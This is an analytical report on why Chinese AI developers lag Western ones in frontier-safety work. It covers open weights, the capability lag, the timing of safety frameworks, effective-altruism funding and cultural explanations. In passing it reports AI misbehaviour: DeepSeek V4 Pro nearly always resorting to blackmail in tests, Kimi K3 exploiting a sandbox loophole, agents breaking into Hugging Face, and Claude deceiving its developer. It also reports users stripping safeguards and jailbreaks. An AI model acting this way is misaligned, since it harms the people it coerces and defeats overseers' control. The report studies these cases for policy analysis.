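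Webster also thinks leaders might pay attention if someone demonstrated that a model could help make a new pathogen. Even then, instead of banning open release, they could order companies to remove dangerous information from training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues describe how easily users strip safeguards from open-weight models, which suggests that refusal training would be the weaker measure. But it would still let officials keep the benefits of openness while showing that they had acted.

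Chinese officials may believe they have time because they expect American companies to encounter new dangers first. The officials could then block the next Chinese release. This would work only if they noticed the danger early enough, because banning the next model would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

They may also believe that they could withdraw a dangerous model inside China. Webster doesn't say this, but his points about domestic control make it plausible. The CAC already decides which AI services may launch, and the most capable models need so much hardware that few people can run them unnoticed, though smaller models are harder to find. But Beijing couldn't delete copies abroad, and someone there could use one to attack a Chinese hospital. Withdrawal would work much better against a chatbot that spreads banned political content than against a model that helps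 with cyberattacks.

Beijing's tolerance of open weights may not last. The heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. In the same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after meetings with large technology companies about limiting foreign access. Graylin thinks the companies may not yet have known, officials may disagree, or the restriction may be narrower than a general move to closed weights.

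Kristy Loke, another contributor to the same account, expects officials to ban clear misuse and dangerous capabilities while still allowing open release if a company can show it has taken care. They might use risk tiers, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Commercial pressure now encourages companies to skip evaluations, but under such a system a start-up would have to pay for them to get the users and investors that open weights bring.

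## Being behind the frontier

Chinese developers may see little need for frontier-safety work while American companies have the most capable models. If each new danger appears first in an American model, followers can wait, learn what went wrong and deal with it before their own models get that far. If this explains part of the gap in safety work, that part would close as Chinese models caught up, even if developers' attitudes stayed the same.

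### The follower's argument

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made this case to reporters in September 2026. He said American companies, with their massive computing power, may be able to "feel" and "perceive" a type of risk that Chinese companies cannot, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier*. He concluded that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can feel the risks too, though he also called for balancing development and risk. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment, so it would benefit if developers sped up.

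People who don't sell chips also accept his premise. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster (Stan, 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*). Several Chinese experts told Webster that Americans would probably be the first to encounter loss of control or misaligned behaviour. Webster adds that Chinese officials could learn from the American response to an incident, require a specific safeguard and let open releases continue.

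Start-ups may also reason, as Labenz thinks Meta did about its Llama models, that if a capability that has been public for a year were going to cause a disaster, it would probably have done so already. On the Cognitive Revolution, he adds that people had had that year to jailbreak OpenAI's models and see what they could do. But the comparison between start-ups and Meta is his own, and he doesn't quote any start-up giving this reason.

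### How long the lag is

Most current estimates of the capability lag fall between four and nine months, though they measure different things. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for January to May 2026. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best closed models are American. The average lag was four months if an open model counted as having caught up once it was plausibly as good as the closed one, and six months if its estimated score had to be higher. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the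 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier since September 2024.

Followers care most about the time between the first American model at a given level and the first Chinese one, because that is how much warning they get. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched it on the index in April 2026, eight months later. The real lag could be longer than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that American companies don't always release their best models.

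Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI measured the lag for cyberattacks. On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two models lagged further on a simulated corporate network, where a model has to combine many skills into a complete attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not the best of its time.

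Informal estimates are similar. Webster describes a consensus in Silicon Valley that China is roughly six months behind. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. In the same article, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, warned that Chinese developers might have much better models that they haven't released. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top models at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reports, but a percentage on a benchmark doesn't translate directly into months.

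How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Moonshot model from July 2026, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Kimi K3 scored less than half the American average at writing exploits on ExploitBench. A Chinese model can therefore be nearly level in general but well behind in a dangerous skill, which supports the follower's argument for as long as the gap lasts.

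### What followers can learn by waiting

Eight months without a disaster is weak evidence that a capability is safe. If models at some level created a 5% chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through eight months without one would still be about 97%. Followers would therefore usually see no disaster, whether the capability was dangerous or harmless.

The American record also comes from models whose developers could monitor users and ban them. This mattered less with GPT-4, which was easy to jailbreak, so the public could see what it would do without its safeguards. FAR.AI has since found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A year without serious incidents involving those models would be weak evidence of what equally capable models would do for someone who had removed their refusals.

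The start-ups' reasoning has become weaker as the leading American companies have become more careful, because some capabilities don't reach the public before a follower acquires them. Webster notes that Anthropic gave Mythos only to organisations it trusted and then developed a less capable version for general release. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model as capable as the original, it couldn't argue that the public had already had that capability for months.

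Experience with American models is also a poor guide to whether a particular Chinese model is misaligned, because that depends on how its developer trained it. In Agarwal's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly always resorted to blackmail and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. DeepSeek can learn from Anthropic's research that blackmail is worth testing for, but it has to test its own model.

There are signs that Chinese developers are already encountering some of the risks Xu had in mind. The Korea Times column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* reports a finding by the American company Frontier Security that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox during cybersecurity testing. It also cites a paper, co-written by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Neither is as serious as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but both concern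 the kind of behaviour that has alarmed American companies.

A company that waits also loses time it needs to prepare. According to FAR.AI, the strongest American safeguards took more than a year to build. A Chinese company that started work only when an American one reported a new danger would have four to nine months before its own models caught up. It could save time by copying published methods, but only if it already had people who knew how to use them.

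Being behind the frontier is a much better reason to do less exploratory research than to leave known weaknesses unfixed. A company with few chips can reasonably let Anthropic discover new kinds of deception and then test for the ones Anthropic reports. That could explain why Chinese companies publish little alignment research, but not why DeepSeek left V4 Pro open to an attack that was already public.

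### Fourteen months and three years

The history of safety frameworks is one test of how much the lag explains. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, when the best models were at the level of GPT-4, released that March.

DeepSeek-V2 was the first Chinese model to reach GPT-4's level, in May 2024. It scored 125.5 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-4 scored 125.8, close enough for Epoch AI to treat them as equal. DeepSeek-V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4, the longest delay Epoch AI found. The scores of these early models are uncertain by several points, so a more cautious choice for the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 129.3 in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4.

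If Chinese companies had adopted frameworks with the same delay, the first would have appeared between November 2024 and June 2025. This is a fairly reasonable expectation, since Z.ai had promised in Seoul to publish one by February 2025. The Chinese signatories still had no framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Cognitive Revolution.

DeepSeek published its policy on systemic risk in December 2026, 39 months after Anthropic's framework and 36 months after OpenAI's. Counting a framework that other organisations wrote with Z.ai might shorten the delay, but it would still be more than two years. Measured from when each company's country first had a model at GPT-4's level, Anthropic took six months to publish a framework, OpenAI took nine, and DeepSeek took 31. The lag in capability therefore accounts for between a third and a half of DeepSeek's delay.

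This calculation uses only a few dates, and a framework is only one kind of safety work. DeepSeek's policy may also have existed internally for some time before the company published a summary of it. Even so, the lag would have to be more than twice Epoch AI's estimate to explain the whole delay.

### Other companies that were behind

Anthropic was itself behind the frontier when it published the first framework. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare Anthropic with other companies whose models were behind the best one at the time.

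| Company and model | Release | Score | Points behind the best model | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.1 | 6.7 | Published two months later |
| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 3.0 | Summary published in December 2026 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 132.7 | 11.3 | Already published |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | May 2025 | 134.9 | 11.9 | No full framework by mid-2026 |
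| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | July 2025 | 145.3 | 2.2 | None by June 2026 |

By this measure, DeepSeek and Alibaba were closer to the frontier in 2025 than Anthropic was when it published its framework. Meta was further behind than either of them and already had a framework. Only Mistral fits the idea that companies far behind the frontier do little. A difference in points doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months, and the margin of error for Anthropic's Claude 2 is wide enough that it may have been nearly level with GPT-4. But Meta's gap is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

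xAI is the opposite case, a company roughly level with the American leaders in 2025 where the Future of Life Institute could find no meaningful safety team. Being at the frontier evidently doesn't make a company do the work, and being behind it didn't stop Anthropic or Meta from doing some.

### Precaution and evidence

A defender of the Chinese companies could call the comparison of dates unfair. The first American frameworks were precautionary, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed that its 2023 models could cause a catastrophe. A company that acts only on evidence of danger had no reason to publish a framework when its models reached GPT-4's level, whatever the date.

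Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab gave a Chinese version of this position in a 2024 speech, where he proposed a "45-degree line" on which safety and capability rise together. Labenz thinks this implies that building very strong protection against capabilities that don't exist yet has little point. But Labenz also reports that in Concordia AI's monitor, open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, tend to fall below the line, while closed models are on it or slightly above. By Zhou's standard, Chinese safety work lags behind the capabilities that Chinese models already have.

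If American companies took precautions when their models reached GPT-4's level, and Chinese companies with equally capable models waited for evidence of danger, then being behind can't explain the difference. The explanation would be that Chinese companies want more proof of danger before they act.

DeepSeek's policy applies its strictest conditions only to models at the global frontier. This makes sense if American companies will already have discovered and disclosed the dangers of any less capable model. Xu doubts that outsiders know this much. He said that perhaps only the American companies know how advanced their models are.

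Chinese companies seem to have waited for evidence before acting on cyberattacks recently. Moonshot curbed its model's hacking skills in October 2026, after Anthropic's report on Mythos and Kimi K3's results in UK AISI's tests. Chinese officials had also begun to warn about frontier models by then, so Moonshot may have learned of the evidence partly from those officials.

The same pattern has not appeared in biology. Anthropic added safeguards against biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 passed Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index two months later, and GLM-5.1 was well ahead of it by April 2026. The index doesn't measure skill in biology, so these models may have reached the dangerous level later than their scores suggest. But that would be a reason to test them. GLM-5.1's successor still refused none of the biology tasks SaferAI gave it.

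## Effective altruism and the nonprofit sector behind Western safety work

Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before anyone had shown that their models could cause a catastrophe. They may have acted early because both had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that began by asking which charities do the most good per dollar. During the 2010s, some of its members came to see advanced AI as a threat to everyone alive, and a few were rich enough to pay others to work on it. China had no such donors. If this explains much of the gap between Chinese and Western developers, Western companies with few ties to the movement should also have been slow to act.

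### The donors and the first companies

The movement's largest AI donor is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). In 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

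Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, put money into companies as well as charities. He was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In May 2021 he led the first investment round in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had just founded. The round raised $124 million, and the other investors included Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022, months before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

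Anthropic might have found ordinary investors instead, since its founders had worked on OpenAI's best models. But investors who shared the founders' worries were less likely to object when the company spent money on safety.

Some of that money may return to the movement. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy*. The wiki's estimate, based on the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026, is that people at Anthropic will give between $27 billion and $76 billion to causes close to effective altruism. That is a guess that depends on future share prices and on donors keeping their promises, but even a tenth of the lower figure would be several times what all AI safety donors gave in 2025.

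### Evaluators and training programmes

The movement also built organisations that AI companies could consult. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. In early 2023 the team tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could acquire resources and copy themselves.

In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, described what it called responsible scaling policies, under which a company would pause if its protections fell short of its model's capabilities. These were the forerunners of today's frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month and credited the team's advice. METR later compared the companies' frameworks and listed their common elements, so a company with few safety experts could see what to include in its own.

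Other nonprofits depend more visibly on money from the movement. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports recommendations of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which worked with Anthropic on the experiment in which Claude deceived its developer. Epoch AI, the source of the capability index, is getting $68 million over three years. FAR.AI, which broke the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, raised over $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of a former Google chief executive, among the main backers. Much of what outsiders know about the safety of Chinese models therefore comes from groups that these donors support.

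Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, supply the staff. According to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, MATS takes on more than 100 people a year, and 78% of its alumni work in alignment. These figures are rough. The wiki also says Coefficient spent about $50 million on AI safety in 2024, while Coefficient's own figure, which includes security and training, is $168 million.

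BlueDot Impact, a training organisation to which Coefficient gave $25.6 million in 2025, offers grants of up to $200,000 directly to people changing careers to work on AI safety or biosecurity. It decides in 12 days on average. Coefficient itself took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for him to set up an institute.

### How much of the money comes from the movement

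Manifund, which runs a platform for such grants, has compiled the most detailed list of donors. The table uses its figures, some of which are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
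| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total, or 72%, although its own figure for AI safety that year is $351 million. Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the movement's own Long-Term Future Fund together account for about 95%. The total counts some money twice, because these funders give to one another, and it includes some grants for other purposes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants that year went to AI.

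ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* estimates Western AI safety philanthropy at $250–600 million a year. Coefficient's 2025 commitments alone mean that the true figure for that year must be in the upper part of the range. The 2026 total looks far larger partly because Coefficient counts money when it commits it, though grantees may spend it over several years.

Few people control this money. Tallinn and Moskovitz together provide all of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Coefficient Giving has been looking for other donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from outside Good Ventures that year across all its causes. If the 2026 forecasts hold, Coefficient's share of AI safety giving will fall to 54%, partly because the OpenAI Foundation has started to give and partly because donors such as Longview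 and Macroscopic plan to give much more.

These shares cover only philanthropy, but companies pay for most of the testing and safeguards on their own models. People at AI companies told Scott Alexander that a full evaluation programme could cost one company at least $250 million. If they are right, three such programmes would cost more than all the philanthropy in the 2025 column. The movement pays for nearly all the independent research, training and outside scrutiny, but probably for only a small part of Western frontier-safety work as a whole.

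### Why China has no counterpart

China has the private wealth for a similar network. ChinaTalk cites Forbes' count of 539 Chinese billionaires, worth $2.2 trillion, and notes that one or two of them could finance a sizeable field. American billionaires are worth almost four times as much, but Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023, 27 times the roughly $21 billion given in China. Greater wealth therefore explains only part of the difference in giving.

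The donors differ too. Individuals supplied 67% of American giving that year and companies 7%, while in China companies supplied 77% and individuals 22%. A company that depends on the government's goodwill has little reason to back an obscure cause that officials haven't endorsed, whereas Moskovitz and Tallinn needed nobody's approval. Most Chinese donations go to established causes, with 37% for health and 25% for education. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, about $2 billion, but the category doesn't show how much went to AI safety.

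Lack of interest in AI safety is only one reason for the shortage of money in China's field. Chinese philanthropy is also small, and donors seldom support speculative work of any kind. Even if Chinese donors had given AI safety the same share of all donations as Coefficient's $351 million would be of American giving, the field would have received about $13 million a year, slightly less than Alexander's estimate of Apollo Research's yearly budget alone.

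The government also supervises nonprofits closely. The Charity Law of 2016 gave charities a clearer legal status and tax incentives, but they have to register, disclose their finances and accept official supervision. A 2023 amendment added that charitable work must uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. ChinaTalk argues that Beijing wanted private money to help deliver public services without creating independent centres of political organisation. Public distrust after a series of corruption scandals at large charities is another obstacle.

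On the Cognitive Revolution, Labenz describes the result as a nonprofit sector of service organisations that address obvious social problems. He contrasts it with the United States, where people with an unpopular idea need to convince only one wealthy patron. Western AI safety was unpopular for years, and he doubts the field would exist if its founders had needed government approval.

Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Under China's Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, a foreign nonprofit may run or finance activities in China only if it registers a representative office, which public-security authorities oversee, or files a temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary activity has to pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner has to account for it separately.

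Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that in the years after the law, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home. The law was a response to foreign groups working on subjects such as human rights, not AI safety. Still, a large American grant to a Chinese group that wanted to slow AI development would look to many officials like foreign interference in a strategic industry. It could also discredit the Chinese researchers who accepted it. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing would probably not allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risk.

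The law does leave some room. Astralis, a British foundation with a Swedish sister organisation, names international cooperation and AI safety capacity in Asia, including China, among its main purposes. It takes no money from governments or major AI companies, and it planned to raise about $100 million in 2026. But none of the Astralis grantees that Manifund lists is in mainland China. They include a Singapore safety hub, a group working on European law and an institute for long-term governance.

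### Concordia AI and other Chinese organisations

China and Hong Kong have a few effective-altruist groups, made up mostly of students, but they can't offer members much of a career. In an essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino writes that he met many talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full time. He found that AI safety was "more of a hobby" outside a poorly funded PhD track and a handful of positions, and that graduates were expected to get a "real" job eventually.

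Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, is the main exception. Its head, Brian Tse, was earlier an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of an Oxford institute at the centre of the effective altruism movement. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023) summarises a survey of about 160 pages that the organisation published under its earlier name, Concordia Consulting. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes Concordia as a bridge between Chinese and American researchers.

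Concordia AI does several of the jobs that separate nonprofits do in the West. It tests models, as FAR.AI does, and it helped Shanghai AI Lab write a risk framework, much as METR helped Anthropic. In July 2026 Concordia AI published its yearly survey, launched the second version of its risk monitor and held a safety forum at the World AI Conference, where Yoshua Bengio spoke alongside Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. This range of work makes Concordia AI useful, but it also leaves much of China's independent safety field dependent on one organisation.

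State-backed bodies provide most of the other jobs. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme, but like the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence it also trains models, so safety competes with other work for money. ChinaTalk notes that the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents Chinese institutions abroad, began in February 2025 with no budget or staff of its own, as a network of people who already worked at places such as Tsinghua University and CAICT. Some Chinese companies try to sell safety testing, which gives them an income but makes their work depend on what customers will buy.

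The association nevertheless shows that a small, well-connected group can have influence without rich patrons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes it to internationally connected policy entrepreneurs who gave it a form that suited China's domestic politics, and says it may have influenced the leadership's thinking on catastrophic risk. Its members work through the state, whereas Western effective altruists took jobs at the AI companies.

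ChinaTalk says independent Chinese AI safety has "basically no money", but EconoTimes points out that nobody has published figures on how much these groups receive. Concordia AI counted 11 key Chinese research groups working on frontier safety in May 2024 and 28 by July 2026, 20 of them at universities. This growth without a large donor is evidence against the idea that Chinese safety research needs its own equivalent of Coefficient before it can expand.

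### Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Western companies outside the effective altruism movement are the best test of whether the movement's absence explains the Chinese record. All of them have some links to it, so the table lists each company's main links and the date of its first frontier safety framework.

| Company | Links to the movement | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders, early investors, advice from METR | September 2023 |
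| OpenAI | Early grant, board members, staff | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Tallinn's early investment, some safety staff | May 2024, days before the Seoul summit |
| Meta | Few | February 2025, a week before the Paris summit |
| Microsoft | Few of its own, but a large investor in OpenAI | February 2025, days before Paris |
| Amazon | Few of its own, but a large investor in Anthropic | February 2025, as the Paris summit opened |
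| xAI | Musk's early gifts to safety research, an outside adviser | Draft in February 2025, as Paris opened; full version in August |
| Mistral | Few | No full framework by mid-2026 |

The order of publication fits the explanation well. The two companies with the closest ties published first, and the companies with few ties waited until just before a deadline they had accepted in Seoul. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published within about a week of one another, and it is unlikely that all four reached the same conviction about catastrophic risk at the same time.

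Model capability could also explain some of this order, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the best models in 2023 and 2024. xAI helps separate the two explanations. Its models were at the frontier by 2025, but it had only a draft by the Paris deadline. Its founder, Elon Musk, had warned about AI for a decade and gave $10 million to safety research through the Future of Life Institute in 2015, but his concern was evidently not enough for xAI to finish on time.

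The Institute's low grades for xAI deserve some caution. Tallinn co-founded the Institute, whose index gives credit for the kinds of documents and tests that people in the same network developed. Anthropic and OpenAI may score well partly because they helped decide what counts as good safety work. But this can't explain why FAR.AI found xAI's safeguards so much easier to break than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

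Legal requirements then seem to have pushed some of the late companies further, since they published fuller frameworks in 2026 as American and European deadlines approached. Google is a mixed case. Conviction probably played a part, since DeepMind had its own safety researchers long before the Seoul summit, but it published its framework just before world leaders met, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still had weak safeguards two years later.

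Meta, Microsoft and Amazon adopted safety frameworks without sharing effective altruists' beliefs. But they used a format that METR and Anthropic had already developed, and the Seoul promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk closely resembles that format. The movement therefore influenced even companies that had little contact with it.

Z.ai, in Beijing, and Mistral both made the same promise with the same deadline, and neither published anything. Chinese nonprofit law alone therefore can't explain why Z.ai missed the deadline. Both companies were smaller and poorer than Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, whose large legal and policy departments can produce a framework whether or not the engineers care about it. Alibaba also has the money and the departments to produce one, but it still had no framework in June 2026.

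### Starting the work and continuing it

There is a fairly strong case that effective altruism was needed to start frontier-safety work. Before 2020 few governments or companies would pay for research on dangers from systems that did not yet exist, but the movement's donors would. They supported the researchers and, in Anthropic's case, the company that produced the first frameworks and many of the first tests. DeepMind's founders had their own worries about AI, so some version of the field would probably have appeared without the movement, but it would have been smaller and later.

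Whether safety work still needs the effective altruism movement depends on who does it. OpenAI provides a rough test. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and two directors with ties to effective altruism, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. OpenAI published its first safety framework the following month. That alone is weak evidence, because the framework was already in preparation, but the company also kept investing in safeguards after several leading safety researchers left in 2024. By 2026 its safeguards were among the strongest that FAR.AI tested. OpenAI's customers, regulators and reputation give it reasons to continue whatever its directors believe.

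Money has also come from technology companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 with Tallinn and several foundations. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of a £27 million alignment fund at UK AISI, and Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. These companies have commercial reasons to want agents that customers can trust.

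Independent scrutiny still depends far more on philanthropy than companies' own testing does. If Coefficient stopped giving, Google would keep testing Gemini, but Epoch AI and Redwood Research would lose most of their planned growth, and FAR.AI would lose one of its main supporters. Companies could pay such groups directly, but an evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it evaluates has a reason to be lenient.

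The lack of an early movement excuses Chinese companies' late start more than it excuses their doing little now. They didn't have to spend ten years persuading people that dangerous-capability tests were worth inventing. METR's account of what a framework should contain is public, and so are many of the tests. A Chinese tech company told Labenz that it has an AI agent read American safety discussions and write a report on them every day. DeepSeek published its risk policy in 2026 without any known support from effective altruists.

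Chinese companies still lack a supply of people who joined the industry because they feared what it might build. In the United States, programmes such as MATS train such people, and grants support them until a company or nonprofit hires them. Some then get a say in how a company tests and releases its models. Chinese universities are training more safety researchers every year, but a researcher at Tsinghua has no say in when Moonshot releases its next Kimi model.

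## Cultural and philosophical explanations and their critics

Effective altruists are a small minority in the United States, but their fears about AI have parallels in American culture, from the robots of *The Terminator* to biblical prophecies of the end of the world. Some writers argue that Chinese culture has fewer such parallels and gives people more reasons to stay calm. If they are right, Chinese developers may do less about catastrophic risk because the danger seems less real to them.

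### Harmony with machines and a world without an end

Bing Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, gives the fullest version of the philosophical argument. Song directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center and offers three reasons why there has been "much less panic" in China than in the West about existential risk from AI:

- Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans at the top of the universe. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a machine more capable than people would be just another kind of superior being.
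- The *I Ching*, the ancient Book of Changes, treats constant change as the normal state of the world. An uncertain future is then not a fault that somebody has to correct.
- All three traditions begin with self-cultivation. Many Chinese philosophers therefore ask first whether humans are good enough to create moral machines.

The third reason has the clearest implications for developers, because a developer who thinks human greed is the root of the problem may see little point in testing whether a model deceives its evaluators.

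In Song's account, Chinese philosophers do have concerns about AI. Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family bonds at the centre of their ethics. Many philosophers also want respect for nature to guide and sometimes restrain AI. Many doubt that machines will ever be more intelligent than people, but this is a prediction about technology that an engineer could share without knowing any Confucian philosophy.

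A related argument is that fear of AI comes from Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. A book extract in ThePrint describes "Apocalyptic AI", a way of thinking that combines the Christian hope for a transformed world with science-fiction technologies, and attributes it to researchers. In an interview for the Gwangju Biennale, an art exhibition in South Korea, one speaker argues that Chinese thought is less directed towards a final goal because Daoists see only constant creation and re-creation. Neither text is about AI companies, but together they suggest that Chinese engineers have no familiar story in which machines bring history to an end.

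But the Christian story ends in salvation, so it could just as easily make a developer hurry. Chinese audiences also know stories about extinction. In *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*, published in The Ideas Letter, technology analyst Selina Xu points out that the blockbuster films based on Liu Cixin's novels show science, huge engineering projects and organised effort overcoming the threat of extinction. The difference may be that Chinese audiences expect engineers to prevent it.

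### Engineers and fast growth

On his July 2026 trip, Nathan Labenz tried to find out whether Chinese safety researchers talk about doom as some of their American colleagues do. According to the Cognitive Revolution, he asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether people traded p(doom) numbers, their estimates of the probability that AI will end in catastrophe, over lunch. The professor said no and asked, with real curiosity, "Do Americans do that?" He also hadn't read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario about a race to superhuman AI, and called it "too political".

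Most Americans don't share such numbers. The habit is limited to a small community around San Francisco and a few other cities, and an engineering professor in Ohio might have been just as surprised. The exchange is also weak evidence that a culture without such talk produces less safety work, since the professor in it does a lot of that work.

Another professor told Labenz that his generation was probably the weakest on traditional philosophy in Chinese history, because "we're all engineers." Labenz found that Chinese safety researchers generally prefer models that reliably follow clear rules to models with a good character of their own. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, likewise sees scepticism toward talk of superhuman AI and existential risk, according to a summary on the blog New Savanna (2026). This engineering pragmatism is a different explanation from Song's. It would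 lead developers to wait for a demonstrated fault before acting, regardless of any influence from ancient texts about immortals.

A fourth explanation is economic history. Xue Lan, a leading scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University, said in an interview translated by Pekingnology (2026) that Europeans and Americans remember how painful earlier industrial revolutions were, whereas the technologies were already mature when they reached China. Some of the entrepreneurs Xu met remembered going hungry and eating meat once a year. People whose lives have improved this much have mostly had good experiences with new technology.

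Xue accepts this account of the public mood but still worries about AI. In the same interview, he called loss of control the most concerning kind of AI risk and said humanity must avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers.

### What the polls measure

Polls leave little doubt that people in China are more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. Malay Mail (2026) reports the results of an online Ipsos survey of 23,532 adults in 32 countries, conducted in March and April 2026. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, gives KPMG figures from a 2025 survey of 47 countries.

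| Share who agree | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2026) | 85% | 38% |
| AI products and services make me excited (Ipsos, 2026) | 83% | 33% |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks (KPMG, 2025) | 69% | 35% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the KPMG survey's online samples in emerging economies tend to include too many young, urban and educated people, but adds that the differences between countries remain after the researchers control for age and education.

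The bigger problem is that Ipsos asks every year about "products and services", and none of its standing statements mentions extinction or loss of control. A respondent in Shanghai may be thinking of an app that books hospital appointments. Americans' answers aren't mainly about extinction either. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) finds that they are unusually pessimistic about disinformation, jobs and the economy, and that Canadians, Australians and Britons are similarly nervous.

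Enthusiasm for AI doesn't imply trust in it. In China, 79% of respondents told Ipsos (2026) that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share in any Asia-Pacific market surveyed. Enthusiasm can also coexist with worry. In India, 79% said AI excited them and 63% said it made them nervous.

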